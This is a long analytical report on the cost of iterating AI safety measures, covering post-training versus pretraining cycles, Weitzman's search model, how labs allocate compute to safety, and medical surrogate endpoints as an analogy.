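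A developer that starts with post-training can switch to pretraining if it keeps failing, but it has to do so by the end of the second week, because a pretraining round takes ten weeks. By then it has seen at most two post-training results. In the 50 percent case, the chance that any post-training change can work would fall to about 19 percent after four failures in a row, but only eight weeks would then remain.

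Repeated attempts also give useless measures more chances to pass a test by luck. If a useless measure passes 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 12 will pass is 46 percent. A developer that iterates quickly therefore needs a fresh or stricter test before release, which adds to its costs.

### Trying the change on small models first

Pretraining changes, the slow option, look considerably better if developers try them on small models first. In the example, developers could fit six small-model rounds into the two weeks before the full-size run has to start. The computing seems feasible in that time, since the smaller persona model took 9.9 hours to pretrain, but new data would take longer to prepare.

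Let each small-model round have the same 40 percent chance of success, and let a change that works on the small model have a 60 percent chance of working on the large one. The chance of a working measure is then

(1 − 0.6^6) × 0.6 ≈ 57 percent.

This is better than 40 percent but well below 86 percent. More small-model rounds would hardly help, because no number of rounds could raise the result above the 60 percent chance of transfer. For six small-model rounds to match the post-training option, the chance of transfer would have to be about 90 percent. Making small experiments more reliable would therefore help pretraining measures more than making the experiments cheaper.

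There is some evidence that tests on small models can understate the benefit of a safety measure. Minder and colleagues gave their models moral dilemmas and recorded how often each chose a risky action. In the smaller model, adding comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than adding them only in mid-training. In the larger model, which was also trained on five times as much text, the difference was 19 points. A team that had tested only the smaller model might have chosen the cheaper mid-training version and missed most of the benefit. The 57 percent figure leaves out this kind of mistake because it covers only changes that work in a small model and then fail in a large one.

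Ettinger and colleagues faced a related problem. Small models often do no better than guessing on tests of mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. To compare training data at this scale, they measured how well a model predicted the text of the correct answer, which can improve before the model gets any answers right. They also removed tests whose results varied too much to be useful. These methods measured ability, so a safety team would need to check separately whether they work for its own tests.

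### Which measure to try first

The model of rounds before release compares one kind of measure with another, but a developer can also try several in turn and stop when one works. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a prize inside. She knows what each box costs to open, how long it takes to reveal its prize, and how likely each possible prize is. She opens one box at a time and can keep only the best prize she finds.

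Weitzman gives each box an index, which is the guaranteed prize that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. The calculation is simple for a box that contains a prize *x* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. Let *c* be the cost of opening it and *b* the discount factor over one round, meaning the value today of one dollar at the end of the round. If Pandora already has a guaranteed prize *z* and opens the box, she pays *c*, waits, and ends up with either *x* or *z*. She is indifferent when

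*z* = −*c* + *b* × [*px* + (1 − *p*)*z*].

Solving for *z* gives the index:

*z* = (*bpx* − *c*) / (1 − *b*(1 − *p*)).

The best strategy is to open the boxes in order of index, highest first, and stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the index of every unopened box. Each index depends only on its own box, so Pandora doesn't need to compare every possible order.

A longer cycle lowers the index because it lowers *b*. Suppose a working safety measure is worth $10 million to the developer, and that value shrinks by 1 percent with each week of delay. It could shrink because the developer is impatient or because a newer model might make the work obsolete. A post-training attempt with a 15 percent chance of success, a cost of $100,000 and a one-week cycle then has an index of $8.7 million. The table gives the index of a pretraining attempt with a 40 percent chance of success.

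| Cost of the pretraining attempt | One-week cycle | Ten-week cycle |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $9.5 million | $7.7 million |
| $2.5 million | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |

With equal costs and equal cycles, the developer should try pretraining first, because its index is $9.5 million and post-training's is $8.7 million. If the pretraining cycle takes ten weeks, its index drops to $7.7 million and post-training should come first. Cycle time alone can therefore reverse the order, even between measures that would be equally valuable if they worked. In this example, pretraining's higher cost has a larger effect than its longer cycle. But a pretraining change can cost as little as $100,000 if the developer adds it to a run it would do anyway. The delay then matters more than the cost, and the developer gets only one attempt for each new model.

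The same formula shows how a developer's impatience can distort its choice, as in the drug model of Budish and colleagues. If the public's discount rate is only 0.1 percent a week, the ten-week pretraining attempt at $100,000 has an index of $9.5 million for the public, compared with $9.3 million for the post-training attempt. The public would therefore want the developer to try pretraining first, but the developer would prefer to start with post-training. Both value a working measure at $10 million, so they disagree only because they discount the wait differently.

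### When the slow option should come first

Weitzman's rule sometimes favours the slower option. In one of his examples, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, the first technology is worth 55.5 by itself and the second only 19.7. Yet the company should start with the second, which has an index of 58.0 against 55.8 for the first. Failure would do little damage because the company could still develop the first technology, and success would save so much that the company could stop searching.

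This is a reason for an AI developer to try a slow measure early if it might work much better than the others. In the earlier example, the developer should still try pretraining first, at $2.5 million and ten weeks per attempt, if success were worth $18 million rather than $10 million.

The argument relies on the developer having time to fall back on something else. Weitzman points out that if the company could develop only one technology, it should choose the first, and that a binding deadline has a similar effect. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the rule can do when boxes expire. In a version of its example, two boxes each have a 1 percent chance of containing 100. Otherwise the first contains 1 and the second contains nothing. Opening either costs about 0.99, but Pandora can open the first only in round one. The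 first box has an index of 1 and the second has an index of 1.01, so the rule tells her to open the second. The first box then expires, and her expected gain is about 0.01. It would have been at least 1 if she had opened the first box.

Safety measures also have different deadlines. A developer can adjust a filter before and after release, but it has to choose its pretraining data before pretraining begins. If it postpones that choice because post-training has a higher index, it loses the option for that model. A release date therefore limits how many slow rounds a developer can fit in, but it can also be a reason to start with the slow round. Qin and colleagues offer an alternative rule for boxes with deadlines. Pandora chooses in advance which boxes to open, in an order that meets their deadlines, and then accepts the first prize above a certain threshold. On average, this gives her at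 least half of what the best possible strategy would.

Training stages also come in a fixed order, so a developer may have to pretrain a special model before it can find out whether some cheap form of post-training works on it. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) studies a similar constraint, in which Pandora can open some boxes only after opening others. She may have to open an expensive box with little in it to reach better and cheaper ones, and the paper finds that Weitzman's rule no longer applies.

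Weitzman lists several more omissions from his model. Its boxes are independent, whereas a developer can learn from one failed attempt at fine-tuning how the next might go. He thinks that when boxes are related, it is probably better to try those that reveal the most about others, though he has no simple rule for choosing them. Pandora also can't open boxes in parallel or collect a prize while she continues to search. Weitzman notes that if she could, it might make sense to start with a cheap, safe project that brings modest benefits in the meantime. A filter could protect users in this way while the developer works on a slower measure, so adopting it first would be sensible as long as the slower work continues.

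### Buying safety at the lowest cost

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, uses a different model. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (August 2026) describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The developer chooses the measures that reduce risk the most per unit of usefulness lost. There are then two ways to make its AI safer: researchers can invent measures that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade the developer to accept a greater loss.

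The model fits two kinds of developer. One cares about safety as much as its critics do but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. The other cares less but will make concessions up to a certain cost, for instance to keep valuable employees who threaten to leave. If those employees choose the concessions, they have good reason to ask for the measures that add the most safety for a given cost. Redwood Research thinks the model is a poor fit for developers responding to regulators or the public.

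Iteration cost enters the model through the definition of usefulness. One definition Redwood Research suggests is the speed at which the developer progresses towards its goals. A safety measure might, for example, slow progress as much as a 20 percent slowdown of all the developer's staff and computing power would. On this definition, a long experiment reduces usefulness only if it holds up other work. A ten-week experiment on a few spare chips may barely slow the developer, while a two-week delay to a release could use up its whole safety budget.

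The cost of a measure should include failed attempts, just as the cost of an approved drug includes the drugs that fail. If a developer keeps trying until something works, its expected cost is the cost of a round divided by the chance of success. With the earlier figures, this is about $670,000 for the post-training measure and $6.25 million for the pretraining measure, so the pretraining measure would have to reduce risk more than nine times as much to be equally good value. If the developer counts weeks instead of dollars, the expected times are 6.7 and 25 weeks, and the pretraining measure would have to reduce risk almost four times as much. Weitzman's rule gives a similar ranking when prizes are equal and there is no discounting, since Pandora should then first open the box with the highest chance of success per dollar.

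Ranking safety measures by how much risk they remove per percent of slowdown works best when the developer can adopt them in small amounts. If a large measure can't be divided, the ranking can exclude it even when it would remove the most risk within the slowdown the developer will accept. Suppose a filter removes 3 units of risk for a 1 percent slowdown, a fine-tuning change removes 4 units for 2 percent, and a pretraining change removes 10 units for 10 percent. A developer willing to accept a total slowdown of 10 percent would choose the filter and the fine-tuning change first, removing 7 units of risk. Adding the pretraining change would then exceed the 10 percent limit, although it would have removed 10 units by itself.

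The safety-usefulness model assumes that the cost and benefit of each measure are known. It therefore leaves out the value of trying a measure that is unlikely to work and abandoning it if it fails. Weitzman's model is most useful for such measures. The model of rounds before release allows for failure, but it treats all working measures as equally good and ignores running costs.

Both models also cover only a single AI model or release, although what a developer learns in one round can be useful for years. If a successful pretraining change carried over to five models in a row, its expected cost would fall from $6.25 million to $1.25 million per model. If the developer had to redo the post-training work for each model, the pretraining change would then need to reduce risk about twice as much as the post-training measure to be equally good value. Whether a developer takes this into account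 depends on how far ahead it plans and whether it expects its training methods to stay similar enough for the change to carry over.

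## How much computing power goes to post-training and to safety work?

A safety team can run only as many rounds as its computing power allows. Developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, and the few available percentages measure different things. Some are post-training's share of the computing that goes into one finished model. Others are shares of a company's R&D compute, which is the computing power it uses for research and training rather than for serving customers. These measure either the share used for the final training runs of released models or the share used for safety work. Post-training also improves models' mathematics, coding and other skills, so a company can expand it many times over without giving safety a larger share of its computing power.

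### The growth of post-training

In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used between 1 and 10 percent as much computing power as pretraining. By December of that year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was spending more than 10 percent as much on post-training as on pretraining, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The last three weeks of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 used about 12 percent as many chip-hours as its pretraining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that post-training its early 2026 model Composer 1.5 took more computing power than pretraining the underlying base model.

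Other developers still use very little computing power for post-training. *ENGGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model from the Italian company Engineering Group and gives figures for each stage of training.

| Stage of EngGPT2 | Chip-hours | Share of chip-hours | Share of arithmetic operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 93% | 97% | 23 days |
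| Adaptation to long documents | 2,000 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20 hours |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 5% | 2% | 7 days |
| Post-training | 4,000 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 10 days |

Post-training took 1.6 percent of the chip-hours but about a quarter of the calendar time, because the team ran it on 16 to 64 chips and pretraining on as many as 512. Its share of arithmetic operations was even smaller, because the chips ran at well below 10 percent of their top speed, compared with 21 percent in pretraining. This was partly because they had to wait while the model wrote out answers. A percentage for post-training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to money, chip-hours or operations.

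DeepSeek spent more on post-training to improve performance. Its report lists too little post-training as one of three reasons open models had fallen behind closed ones on difficult tasks. The company trained specialist versions of its model in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work, then used their output to train the final model. It also built more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. The last stage of reinforcement learning combined reasoning, agent tasks and what DeepSeek calls human alignment. The 10 percent figure covers all of this, so it doesn't show how much went to alignment, let alone to preventing dangerous uses.

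The growth of post-training does affect safety work in another way, because repeating post-training alone now saves a smaller share of the compute that a full round takes. For EngGPT2, a full round from pretraining through post-training would take about 63 times as many chip-hours as repeating post-training alone. If post-training uses 10 percent as much compute as pretraining, a full round uses 11 times as much as a post-training round, and if the two stages use the same amount, it uses twice as much. A developer can shorten the wait by testing a change on part of the reinforcement learning, but then it can't be sure the change will last through the rest.

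### How much goes to final training runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final runs with everything else they spent on R&D compute. A final run here includes the pretraining and post-training of a released model. The rest pays for experiments at various sizes, AI-generated training data, basic research and models the companies never release.

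| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They counted models released up to a quarter after the spending period, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. They then converted the arithmetic operations in each run into dollars:

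cost = operations / (top chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Denain and Wu mostly assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On the H800 chips they assumed, a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. To account for this range, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Reinforcement learning adds further uncertainty because the article gives its utilisation as 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another, and halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

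The MiniMax estimate also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed the training of the Hailuo models but couldn't remove the research behind them. Z.ai's share for final runs may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from other companies, and its total R&D spending was probably higher.

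None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the main finding that most of the money goes to something other than final runs. Experiments would make up a smaller share of operations than of spending, though, because they use chips less efficiently. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next.

If most R&D compute goes to experiments and other preparation, the amount of compute each round of testing needs matters a great deal. A safety team that wants a large pretraining experiment has to compete with every other team that wants to test an idea, and the developer has to give up many smaller experiments to run it. A measure avoids this competition only if the developer already trusts it enough to put it straight into the next final run.

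Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how researchers and computing power combine. Software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where the labour can come from people or AI. Tadepalli applies this to AI research in general, and safety research may work differently. If the equation did hold for safety, doubling the price of every experiment would have the same effect as halving the team's computing power, and would slow progress by 27 percent. If AI systems supplied ten times as much research labour and computing power stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of about 3.5. The team would then have far more ideas competing for each chip-hour. Cheap labour from AI could therefore strengthen the preference for inexpensive rounds, unless computing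 power grew along with it.

### Anthropic's estimate for safety work

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show outsiders how fast AI development was moving. One of the three things it measured was how companies allocate computing power. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

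Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The company called the estimate conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The estimate excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power for the company's safety filters (classifiers).

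News reports disagree about what a second number, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the R&D that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all AI R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research. Only IT之家's version concerns safety, and it would mean that safety gets about twice as large a share of the AI-driven work as of R&D overall.

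A single week is also a short period to judge by. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a week, including 6 on safety and 20 on a large training run. When the run ends and those 20 units go to serving customers, safety's share rises to 7.5 percent of the remaining 80 units, although the safety teams' computing power hasn't increased. A figure for a whole year would avoid most of this problem.

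Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure how much effort the company puts into safety. That is fair, but it makes the 6 percent hard to interpret as evidence about iteration cost. Safety teams may use little computing power because their best ideas don't need much to test, or because they have learned to propose small tests, not expecting to get computing power for larger ones. Seeing what a safety team does when its allocation grows would be more informative. If the team immediately starts large pretraining experiments, a lack of computing power probably kept it from running them earlier.

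Even 6 percent can be a lot of money at a company of this size. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of that quarter's spending went to R&D, which is only a guess for illustration, a 6 percent share would be about $300 million, enough to train Olmo 3 from scratch more than 100 times. That is still less than the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, and training has become more expensive since. A safety team with that budget could afford many small pretraining experiments, but probably not a leading model of its own to experiment on.

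### Why more post-training barely changes the safety share

Suppose final runs take a fraction *f* of R&D compute, and post-training takes a fraction *q* of those runs. Let *s* be the fraction of this post-training that is for safety, and let *e* be safety's fraction of all R&D compute outside final runs. Ignoring any safety work in pretraining, safety's share of R&D compute is

*f* × *q* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *e*.

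This example sets *f* at 10 percent, close to the estimate for OpenAI, and uses illustrative values of 5 percent for *s* and 6 percent for *e*. Raising post-training from 10 to 50 percent of each final run then increases the safety share only from 5.45 to 5.65 percent. If *e* also fell to 5 percent, the safety share would drop to 4.75 percent.

The result depends mostly on *e*, since that is where most of the computing power is. Experiments may also shift towards post-training as it becomes more important, but this would raise the safety share only if more of those experiments were about safety. Growth like DeepSeek's, which went largely into reasoning and agent skills, could well lower *s*, because a developer might keep the same safety training while the rest of post-training grows.

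### How much depends on classification

Much AI research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and can also make it less likely to do something its user didn't want. The choice of how to count such work can change safety's measured share of a company's computing power more than any plausible change in what the company does.

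Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular, audited disclosures of how AI companies use their computing power. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Their example disclosure is for a hypothetical company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities R&D, 4 percent on other R&D and 4 percent on safeguard classifiers. Most of the rest is used to serve customers or sits idle.

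These figures are useful for testing different definitions, but they are not measurements from a real company. The table treats the "other R&D" as safety work. The last two rows also assume that a tenth of the capabilities R&D has some safety benefit, and that the company counts all of that tenth as safety work.

| What counts as safety work | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Only R&D without capabilities benefits | All computing power | 4% |
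| Only R&D without capabilities benefits | R&D compute | 6% |
| The same, plus classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 11% |
| The same R&D, plus mixed work but no classifiers | R&D compute | 15% |
| The same R&D, plus mixed work and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 20% |

A company could therefore report anything from 4 to 20 percent for the same use of computing power, depending on the definition it uses. Anthropic's definition is close to the one in the second row, so its 6 percent isn't comparable with a figure from a company that counts mixed work or classifiers.

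The definitions are strict because Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let a company relabel capabilities work as something else. This bias helps enforce a limit, but it will tend to understate how much a company does for safety. Someone checking whether a company has kept a promise to spend more on safety would instead worry that the company might count ordinary product work as safety work.

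How computing power is classified also affects some kinds of safety measure more than others. Dean and Larsen list generating or filtering data as a central example of capabilities work. A company that removed dangerous biology from its pretraining data might have to count both the filtering and the whole training run as capabilities work. Even under a more generous definition, only the small amount of extra computing power used for filtering would count as safety work. The computing power used to run a filter on the finished model is easy to see if the company reports classifiers separately. A developer could therefore make its model safer by switching from such filters to cleaner pretraining data, and still report less computing power for safety.

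Outside checks would help, although they may not be precise enough for such small shares. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could exceed the entire 4 percent for other R&D in their example. They also propose that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work classified as not improving capabilities. Those descriptions could reveal that a company's definition is doubtful, even if the exact percentage remained uncertain. Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators check its measurements.

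### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the following four years. This is separate from the 20 percent that OpenAI later gave as the overhead of monitoring.

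OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent is more than three times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the two percentages have different bases. Anthropic measured a share of the computing power it used for R&D in one week. OpenAI promised a share of a fixed amount, which would become a smaller part of the company's computing power as the total grew. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year. If OpenAI had permanently set aside 20 percent of its mid-2023 spending level for the team, and the total had grown at that rate, the team's share would have fallen to about 7 percent by mid-2024 and 2 percent by mid-2025. The decline could have been slower if the computing power "secured" in 2023 included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

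The team doesn't seem to have received even that. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team's computing power had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. His unnamed sources also said that the company had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing in the first year and most of it in the fourth.

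When he left, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. He saw the problem directly, although he was also leaving after disagreements with the company's leadership. His account and Kahn's report are fairly good evidence that a safety team can run short of computing power at a company that spends billions of dollars on R&D. Neither shows which experiments the team would have run with more, so we don't know whether the shortage pushed it towards measures that needed less computing power per round.

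## What happens in medicine when a quick measure stands in for the real outcome?

When a test would take too long or cost too much, a team can use a proxy instead. Drug companies have done this for decades with surrogate endpoints. They have often run the longer trial afterward, so there is a record of how well the surrogates predicted the real outcome.

### How a surrogate shortens a trial

A trial has to run until enough patients have had the event it counts, so counting an event that happens sooner than death can shorten the trial. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from HER2-positive early breast cancer, in which the tumour cells make too much of a protein that drives growth. After surgery, it takes about 13 years for 20 percent of patients to die, but about 6 years for 20 percent to die or have their cancer return. A trial that counts both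 events could therefore finish in about half the time.

The saving is only useful if a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the real outcome. Buyse and colleagues describe two ways to check this. The simpler check is whether patients who do well on the surrogate also live longer, which requires data from only one group of patients. The harder check is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also lengthen life more, which requires several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and survival. The harder check produces R², a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the variation in treatments' effects on survival that can be predicted from their effects on the surrogate.

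The breast cancer surrogate passed both checks. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, R² was 0.85, although this leaves out one trial with unusual results. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists blood pressure as a well-established surrogate in heart disease. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, while a trial that counts heart attacks and strokes usually takes years. The same article expresses more doubt about blood glucose. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose effectively, but the European Union later took it off the market.

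### Why correlation isn't enough

Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left. Buyse and colleagues report that these patients had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others. Yet the disappearance of tumours was a poor surrogate for judging treatments. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, how much a treatment increased the number of tumours that disappeared barely predicted how well it prevented relapses (R² = 0.03).

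A surrogate measure can predict which patients will live longer even when a drug that improves it doesn't extend anyone's life. Suppose half of patients have a mild cancer, with a 90 percent chance of living ten years, and half have an aggressive one, with a 50 percent chance. An old drug clears the tumour in 20 of every 50 mild cases and 5 of every 50 aggressive ones. A new drug clears 40 of the mild cases and the same 5 aggressive ones, raising the share of tumours cleared from 25 to 45 percent. Neither drug changes how long anyone lives, so ten-year survival is 70 percent with both. Yet among patients who take the new drug, 86 percent of those whose tumour disappears survive ten years, compared with 57 percent of the rest.

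Buyse and colleagues give two further reasons. A drug may improve the surrogate but harm patients in some other way. Doctors may also act on the surrogate, for instance by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer. If the stronger treatment works, patients on the worse drug catch up in survival.

A surrogate can also become less reliable as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers tested the time until the cancer grew or the patient died as a surrogate for survival. R² was 0.98 in ten older trials, when patients had few other drugs if the first one failed, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. New kinds of drug can also make a surrogate less reliable. *The Relationship Between Response Rate and Survival Benefits in Randomized Immunotherapy Studies* (Stebbing, 2025) analysed 55 trials of drugs that help the immune system attack cancer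 and found that tumour shrinkage was only weakly correlated with survival.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart disease. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, and survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. It was plausible that the extra beats caused these deaths because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, they make the heart pump less blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that is fatal without quick treatment. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

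The FDA had approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had already linked it to new rhythm problems in some patients, especially those with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether flecainide and two other drugs, encainide and moricizine, prevented deaths. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

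Doctors in the trial first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to see whether any drug suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989 they had enrolled 2,309 patients, and for 1,727 of them they had found a drug that did. The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure.

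The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of 10 months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The drugs caused nearly five extra deaths for every 100 patients. They also worsened the problem they were meant to prevent, since 33 patients on the drugs died from an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. The final count in Journal Watch was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

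Moricizine stayed in the trial, and the researchers changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they stopped this part early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit was unlikely.

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence that international guidelines ask for: a plausible mechanism, a link between the surrogate and the outcome in patients, and trials in which treatments changed both in the same direction. Extra heartbeats had the first two, but the third had not been tested until this trial. The result applies most clearly to people like those in the trial, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since been too quick to apply it to patients with other heart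 conditions.

### The record of accelerated approval

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

*Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a JAMA study that followed 46 cancer drug approvals for more than five years and found that 43 percent had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cover more approvals.

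| Study | Accelerated approvals | Showed a benefit | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 43% (survival or quality of life) | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 30% (survival) | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 33% of converted approvals (survival) | 61% | 18% | 20% |

The surrogate may have been right in some of the cases where no survival benefit was shown. For 33 of the 90 approvals that Naci and colleagues studied, nobody yet knew whether the drug lengthened life. Of the other 57, 47 percent had a survival benefit. Patients in a comparison group may also switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which can hide a benefit. According to a commentary in AJMC, clinical benefit can reasonably be defined in several ways, and the FDA accepts more than one.

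The FDA's decisions still rest heavily on surrogates, even at the confirmatory stage. The JAMA study counted 48 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023 that the FDA had converted to regular approval. The agency based 40 percent of those conversions on survival, 44 percent on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and seven on tumour shrinkage. Most cancer drugs don't go through accelerated approval at all. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports on a JAMA study of the past two decades, which found that most approvals for adult cancers were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates.

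Early access helped some patients a great deal. Naci and colleagues estimate that it gave Medicare patients 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of those years. Another 41 added none, and four seem to have shortened patients' lives. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, which is well above what US health economists usually consider good value. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive. In records from ordinary care, most of the drugs studied had better results than existing treatments. However, patients in such records aren't randomly assigned to treatments, and three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

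Confirmation has often been slow. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time from accelerated approval to conversion was 3.1 years, and to withdrawal 3.8 years. Among converted approvals, the median was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had already started when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it hadn't. Some of this gap may be because companies start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed. Drugs that turned out to lengthen life were also converted sooner, after 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others, so a long wait is weak evidence that a drug doesn't lengthen life. RAPS reports that 56 percent of a group of 50 non-cancer products still had only accelerated approval.

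In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval or start within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also now withdraw approvals more quickly, according to a spokesperson in a HealthDay report (2024). Nearly all the approvals in these studies came before the law, so it is too early to judge the law's effect from them.

### Better tests or more candidates

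Companies also rely on quick measures much earlier, when they choose which molecules to try in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked whether it helps more to test more candidates or to use a test that predicts better. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

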